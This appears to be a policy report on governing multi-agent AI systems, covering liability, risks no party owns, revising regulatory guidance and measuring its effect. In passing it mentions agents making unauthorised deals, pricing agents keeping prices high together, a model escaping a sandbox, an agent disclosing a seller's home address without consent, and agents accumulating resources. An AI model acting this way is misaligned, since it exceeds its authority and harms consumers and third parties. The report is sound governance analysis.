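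Software can look for clusters of agents that joined at the same time and mostly praise one another. This catches careless attackers, but patient ones can avoid detection by varying their behaviour. Another option is to charge a $50 deposit for each identity, so the 90 false ones would cost $4,500. That would deter someone who hopes to steal $1,000 but not someone who hopes to steal $100,000. The insurer can protect itself further by paying new suppliers only on delivery, whatever their score.

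### Who remains responsible

The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), a paper by the forum's four UK regulators, states that an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law doesn't change because its agents act autonomously. This is according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) likewise tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CMA's guidance and the FCA's expectations for financial firms both cover agents supplied by another company.

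The insurer must therefore correct an unlawful decision even if its model supplier is to blame. It might recover the cost from the supplier later, if their contract allows. The rule is sensible because the customer chose the insurer and can't know which companies built its agents. It also gives the insurer a reason to limit what those agents can do.

The rule is less helpful when two organisations' agents cause harm together. In the dispute over the word "authorised", the insurer and the garage are each responsible for their own agent, and neither agent malfunctioned. The law firm Wiggin reports that the forum recognises that interactions between agents may make responsibility harder to establish. A regulator could reduce the damage by requiring the company that deals with the customer to put things right before settling with the other company.

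Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could also come under UK financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. In a November letter to ministers, the DRCF (2026) set out what its members expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Gaps remain elsewhere in the supply chain, and Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that these are especially serious for the developers of AI models.

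Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, the EU's AI Act treats linked agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into small parts. But as Nugteren explains, the Act still has a gap for agents under separate control. Where the Act applies, each provider reports only what its own logs contain, so two providers could each file an accurate report on the same incident without either describing the exchange that caused it.

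Nugteren would divide responsibility according to what each company can see. Model developers would document how their models are known to interact and disclose where they haven't tested this, while system providers and deployers would test in their own settings. A regulator could adopt this division in guidance without waiting for a new law.

### Risks that fall to nobody

| Risk | Deployer | Platform | Standards body | Regulator |
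|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms give a term different meanings | Asks before acting | Defines the term for its members | Defines it across platforms | Can endorse a common definition |
| An agent makes an unauthorised deal | Limits and rechecks its authority | Adds a cancellation period | Sets a format for proof of authority | Can require a cancellation period |
| Agents keep prices high | Tests its pricing agent | Watches for matching rises | Has little role | Investigates the market |
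| One party poses as many | Ignores unverified reports | Ties accounts to owners | Sets a format for credentials | Can fund or approve an issuer |
| Agents switch sellers all at once | Can do little alone | Adds delays and halts | Can define a common halt signal | Can require halts |
| A failure spreads across platforms | Disconnects its own agents | Stops only its own part | Could bring operators together | Often lacks authority over all of them |

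The last row describes a failure that every party can act on but none can stop. If a malicious tool spread through three marketplaces, each operator could halt its own marketplace while agents carried the tool to a fourth. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted other companies' business.

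No organisation issues trusted identities to agents across the open internet. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. They suggest that a standards body could organise an equivalent for agents with government funding. No one monitors the open environment as a whole either, because there is no platform between the agents to collect the data. Some harms have no obvious culprit even in hindsight, because they result from thousands of small, individually reasonable decisions.

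Researchers have proposed infrastructure that could fill some of these gaps. According to Nugteren, Chan and colleagues suggested verifiable identifiers for agents in 2025, so that an investigator could establish which ones took part in an exchange. Reid and colleagues also draw on work by Chan and colleagues for commitment devices, which make an agent's promise enforceable. For example, software could hold the insurer's $800 until both the insurer and the garage confirm a repair. This would guarantee that the money is available, but the software can't verify that the dent was fixed.

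In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues went further and proposed controlled markets in which agents trade under designed rules. As Reid and colleagues describe them, such markets could ration shared resources through prices or quotas, halt trading in stages, and find dangerous concentrations of ability by mapping which agents influence which others. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that capable agents might win better deals, buy more computing power with the proceeds and become more capable still. A market operator could counter this by capping or taxing resources, but only those it can track. Agents could also trade elsewhere if the rules became too burdensome. Nobody has yet used these designs at scale.

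Until somebody takes on these jobs, guidance should tell deployers to limit their total exposure to agents they can't verify, because a limit for each agent isn't enough. If the insurer allowed deals of up to $500 with any unknown agent, a Sybil attacker with 100 identities could take $50,000. A ceiling of $5,000 a day across all unknown agents would limit the daily loss to that amount, however many identities the attacker used.

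## Keeping the guidance current

A limit on dealings with unverified agents makes sense only while nobody can verify them, which may soon change in Singapore. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, plans a common "know your agent" protocol that customers' agents and financial institutions would use to exchange trusted information, according to *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026). If insurers adopt it, guidance that still treats every customer's agent as unverified will slow down honest customers for little benefit. A regulator therefore needs a routine for correcting outdated guidance and notifying the deployers who relied on it.

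### How regulators revise their guidance now

IMDA's framework has the clearest version history. Version 1.0 appeared on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and version 1.5 followed 17 weeks later. Version 1.5 opens with a list of changes sorted by section, so a firm that knows version 1.0 can go straight to the new advice on managing small changes in complex systems. It ends with a call for case studies and for feedback on whether the framework is practical and whether it leaves out any risks.

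On 5 June, IMDA updated the document again but kept the version number 1.5. The June edition adds a case study from the pharmaceutical company MSD. The list of changes includes the case study but doesn't separate it from May's changes, so a reader of the May edition would have to compare the two editions to see what is new. An extra case study does no harm, but if IMDA had changed a safeguard in the same way, two firms could both say they followed version 1.5 while applying different safeguards.

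Version 1.5 was still the latest in early December, but IMDA has put new technical advice in a separate document. In October it launched a starter kit for testing agents, which covers how to design tests, analyse logs and check safeguards (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Almost nine months earlier, the digital ministry, MDDI, had announced in its launch statement for version 1.0, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, that testing guidelines were on the way.

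NIST has moved much more slowly on multi-agent systems. It published a concept paper for its overlays on 14 August 2025 and an outline of the predictive AI overlay on 8 January 2026, with comments due by 13 February. The latest update to NIST's project page, on 20 October, renamed the project but still listed the multi-agent overlay as a proposed use case, with no draft more than 14 months after the concept paper. The comparison with Singapore is a little unfair, because an overlay prescribes specific controls that organisations may have to implement and audit, so mistakes in it do more harm. But a deployer who waited for the overlay would have had nothing to work from during a year when many firms chose their designs.

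The FCA publishes its guidance on web pages. It regularly updates its agentic AI page, which dates from 24 November, and plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" for firms, policymakers and technology providers, as Albu reports. It also modified its examples of good and poor practice on 1 December, six weeks after publishing them. Web pages are the quickest format to correct and leave nobody with an outdated download. However, unless the regulator keeps dated copies, a firm that followed the text in November may struggle to prove in March what the text said.

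### A revision procedure

A regulator could combine the speed of a web page with the traceability of a numbered document:

1. **Separate what lasts from what changes.** A core document holds the definitions, the deployer's responsibilities and the questions an assessment must answer. Annexes hold test methods, message formats and advice on particular protocols. A sentence belongs in the core if it would survive the replacement of every current model.
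2. **Number every version and log every change.** The log gives the reason for each change, the evidence behind it, who has to act and by when.
3. **Review on a schedule.** Six months suits the annexes and two years the core. The regulator publishes the outcome even if it changes nothing.
4. **Start an early review after certain events.** The regulator lists these events in advance.
5. **Issue an urgent notice if waiting would be dangerous.** The notice fits on one page and expires after 90 days unless the regulator moves its advice into an annex.
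6. **Consult in proportion to the change.** A corrected form might need a week and a new safeguard three months. For an urgent notice, the consultation comes afterwards.
7. **Retire old advice openly.** The old text stays at its original address, with the date of withdrawal, the reason and a link to any replacement.

Singapore's financial sector already has something like the split in step 1. MAS sets out its expectations in general guidelines, while a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped produce a toolkit with a detailed handbook, according to TechNode Global. The risk of such a split is that an annex could add new duties without full consultation. If the core tells deployers to test the whole system and an annex raises the number of test runs from 30 to 300, testing may cost ten times as much without any change to the core. An annex should therefore be able to change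 how a deployer meets a duty, but adding a duty or greatly raising its cost should require full consultation.

Version numbers are more useful if each part means something. The first number could change when a completed assessment might no longer be valid, the second when the regulator adds optional advice, and the third for corrections and examples. The framework with the MSD case would then have been version 1.5.1, and deployers could have safely ignored the update.

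The scheduled review matters because readers can't otherwise tell whether unchanged guidance has held up or been neglected. Singapore's framework for traditional AI, for example, was published in 2019 and updated in 2020, but those dates don't show a reader in 2026 whether anyone has checked it since. A line such as "reviewed in June, no changes" would make that clear.

Each document should also state its status on the first page. The DRCF's March paper on agents does this well, with a warning not to treat it as an indication of any member's current or future policy. Without such a label, a compliance officer who reads only a law firm's summary could easily mistake a discussion paper for guidance.

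### When to review early

| Event | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Several firms' agents make the same costly error | Decide within three days whether to issue a notice |
| New protocol | Banks start to use "know your agent" | Review the annex on outside agents before most firms connect |
| Failed safeguard | A study finds that reviewers miss most dangerous requests | Mark the advice "under review" within a week |
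| New ability | A model escapes from a sandbox that met the guidance | Repeat the annex's isolation tests |
| Change in the law | A legislature postpones a deadline | Correct the references within a month |

Not every incident should trigger a revision, because if each one forced a review, the regulator would never finish any. Chee lists several incidents from 2026, including the Medicare breach and the gym waiting list. In another that Chee lists, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

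A better test is whether the incident contradicts the published advice. The gym case contradicts advice that requires approval only above a certain sum of money, so that advice needs to change. The Marketplace case probably doesn't contradict IMDA's guidance, which already suggests human approval before an agent sends messages that can't be taken back. IMDA might add an example, but the larger problem is that an agent acted without the recommended safeguard.

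The Medicare breach prompted a review in Singapore. On 7 October a minister told Parliament that existing rules applied to agents and that the government was reviewing how to adapt and strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Four weeks later, another minister said that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners (AsiaOne, 2026, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*). Deployers can tell from such general statements that advice may change, but not which parts they can still rely on. A notice marking specific paragraphs as "under review" would be more useful to someone who has to approve a system that week.

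Suppose a regulator's Annex C recommends the field "repair cost before deductible", and four insurers report in one week that their agents subtracted the deductible twice, because some garages had already taken it off the bill. All four used the annex's format, so the fault lies in the advice. On day 3 the regulator issues a notice telling insurers to hold automatic payments on bills that mention a deductible. By day 30 it has a draft with an extra field, and after two weeks of consultation it publishes the new annex and withdraws the notice. The log entry might read:

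| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Annex C, 3.0 (replaces 2.4 and Notice 7) |
| Change | New field: "Has the garage already subtracted the deductible?" Answers: yes, no, unknown |
| Reason | Four incident reports of the same double subtraction |
| Who must act | Insurers whose agents read repair bills |
| Deadline | 60 days. Keep holding the affected payments until then |

### What security and aviation can teach

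Since November 2021, CISA, the US cyber security agency, has published a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a standard identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear way to fix or contain it. The directive that created the catalogue gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with most newer flaws and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021.

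The three entry conditions would suit urgent notices about agents, because they keep out alarming stories that nobody can act on. The rest is harder to apply to agents. A software flaw affects particular versions of a product, and the vendor usually supplies a patch, but a misunderstanding between agents depends on how each deployer has connected them, so the regulator can't list the affected systems. It has to describe a pattern and leave each deployer to look for it, which is slower and easier to get wrong.

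Aviation regulators issue binding airworthiness directives when they find an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. They can act quickly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and a day later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to ground about 171 similar aircraft until they had inspected them. Airlines can propose another way to comply if it is equally safe. A new directive names any earlier one it replaces.

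But a directive issued quickly can still be the wrong one. Nine days after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond to a faulty sensor. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and in November 2020 it replaced the directive with one that required new flight-control software. The first directive had left the hazard in place and relied on pilots to react correctly under pressure. A notice that tells an insurer's reviewers to watch for double deductions has the same weakness, so the example above holds the payments instead.

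### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Failures in real businesses | Firms that monitor well report more |
| Supervisory visits | What firms actually do | Supervisors mostly see firms they already regulate |
| Test results | Controlled comparisons | Companies tend to publish their better results |
| Research | Causes, and the effects of safeguards | Many studies use old models, and striking failures are easier to publish |
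| Consultation | Costs and practical obstacles | People with time and a stake in the outcome reply |

Incident reports are the easiest evidence to misread because they seem to count all failures but include only those that firms find. Suppose one insurer's agents make 20 serious errors a year and its staff find 90% of them, while another's make 100 and its staff find 10%. The first insurer files 18 reports and the second files 10. A regulator that revised its guidance to be more like the second insurer's practice would make things worse. The regulator should therefore use the incident form to ask how the firm found each error, and compare the reports with random audits.

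Large suppliers have an advantage in consultations because they can assign staff to write replies. IMDA's list of more than 60 industry contributors includes Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and Tencent. It appears to include no consumer group or trade union, though Singapore's competition and consumer commission is among the eight government agencies that IMDA thanks. All five resources that IMDA recommends on testing also come from suppliers of models, cloud services or tools for building agents (Microsoft, Anthropic, LangChain, Amazon and IBM), and the only one on monitoring is Microsoft's.

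The companies that check agents have an interest too. In October, Singapore accredited its first five companies to test AI systems. Four of them, AIDX Tech, Knovel, PwC and Resaro, also contributed to the framework.

None of this shows that anyone distorted the text. Suppliers know their products' limits better than a regulator does, and testers have seen many agents fail. But a company that sells agents is unlikely to suggest that a firm use ordinary software instead, and a testing company is unlikely to ask for fewer tests. IMDA names its contributors but doesn't say who proposed which change, so an outsider can't check whether either interest affected the text.

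Publishing every comment with the regulator's response would largely solve that. Commenters should also disclose what they sell, and anyone who calls a safeguard impractical should supply a measurement, such as the delay the safeguard added. Twenty near-identical letters should count as one argument. To hear from people who never reply to consultations, the regulator could phone 20 small deployers chosen at random, which would take one employee about a week.

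The views of trade bodies need similar care. UK Finance's request for industry input is sensible on questions of feasibility, but its members would pay for any new requirements, so its view that guidance should wait needs support from a source without that financial interest.

### What each change costs

A revision can make completed assessments out of date. If 2,000 deployers each have three assessments and need six hours to update each one, a revision takes 36,000 hours. If the log records that the change affects only systems that accept customers' agents, and one assessment in ten covers such a system, the total falls to 3,600 hours.

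Many of the remaining changes can wait until the current assessment expires. The insurer's assessment lasts six months, so a non-urgent change would wait three months on average. That delay is acceptable for an improvement to the form but not for a flaw that allows improper payments.

Larger changes need a transition period, and firms usually want a longer one than the regulator first offers. In November 2025 MAS proposed giving financial institutions 12 months to implement its guidelines on AI risk, according to the law firm Linklaters. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026 and allowed more time for Sections 5 and 6. Institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by October 2028, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

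Phasing lets a firm settle who is responsible before it rebuilds its controls. But almost three years will have passed between the proposal and the final date, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents. A bank could still be implementing the general guidelines when the guidance on agents arrives. For annexes that change twice a year, such long transitions would overlap, so 60 days for a changed format and six months for a new safeguard seem more workable. The withdrawal of a safeguard known to be dangerous should take effect immediately.

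Following revisions takes up a larger share of compliance time at small firms. If it takes 40 hours a year, that is about 0.2% of the working time of a ten-person compliance team, but more than 4% for a broker with one half-time compliance officer. The regulator could publish a short edition for simple systems and, apart from urgent notices, change it only once a year. It could also ask suppliers to update the parts of an assessment that describe their own products, since one supplier can do this once for thousands of customers.

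Firms that work in several countries must also keep up with regulators that revise their guidance on different schedules. If three countries each revise twice a year, a firm has six sets of changes to track, and some will conflict. The six cyber agencies already advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, while IMDA accepts high-stakes actions if a person approves them. An insurer can satisfy both by following the stricter advice, but that won't work if two countries require different message formats for the same customer's agent. Singapore's "know your agent" protocol could create this problem if other countries design their own.

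Full harmonisation would be slow, because a joint document can change only when every agency agrees. Regulators could instead share the technical annexes and keep a separate core document for each country, where differences in law matter. Where they can't agree, a public table showing which paragraphs correspond would let a firm complete one assessment and add a page for each country. The table would also have to match the regulators' terms, since NIST's older documents use "AI" where its newer ones use "SI".

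### Measuring whether the guidance works

Downloads reveal very little, because a firm can download a template and never complete it. A regulator could learn more each year by visiting a random sample of deployers and measuring:

- how many know which version is current
- how many have a map of links that matches the system's logs
- how many assessments led to a refusal, a delay or a redesign
- how many days passed between an urgent notice and the deployer's response
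- what share of planted errors the system stops

The first four measure use, and only the last comes close to measuring safety. Incident counts can rise even as failures fall, because they also depend on how many failures firms report. If real failures fall from 100 to 80 while the share that firms report rises from 30% to 50%, the number of reports goes up from 30 to 40. A regulator might then abandon advice that was working.

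Serious failures are also too rare for one year of data to show much about whether a revision worked. Suppose 2% of 500 deployers, or ten firms, normally have a serious failure each year. If only five have one in the year after a revision, the new advice may have halved the risk, but even if the risk had not changed, there would be five or fewer about 7% of the time.

A staggered introduction gives better evidence. Every firm can read a public annex, but the regulator can choose 50 firms at random to get an early deadline and free help, and have another 50 follow six months later. Just before the later deadline, it plants the same errors in test copies of all 100 systems. If the early group's systems stop 75% of the errors and the others stop 60%, the annex and the help probably made a difference. The number of firms matters more than the number of planted errors, because all the errors at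 one firm pass through the same few agents. The method suits new safeguards whose value is uncertain, but it would be wrong to use it for an urgent notice because half the firms would stay exposed to a known danger.

The regulator should also use the results to remove advice. Each incident gives it a reason to add a field or a safeguard, and almost nothing gives it a reason to remove one, so the template will keep growing. If a safeguard has made no measurable difference in two such comparisons, the regulator should withdraw it unless it protects against something too rare to appear in the tests.
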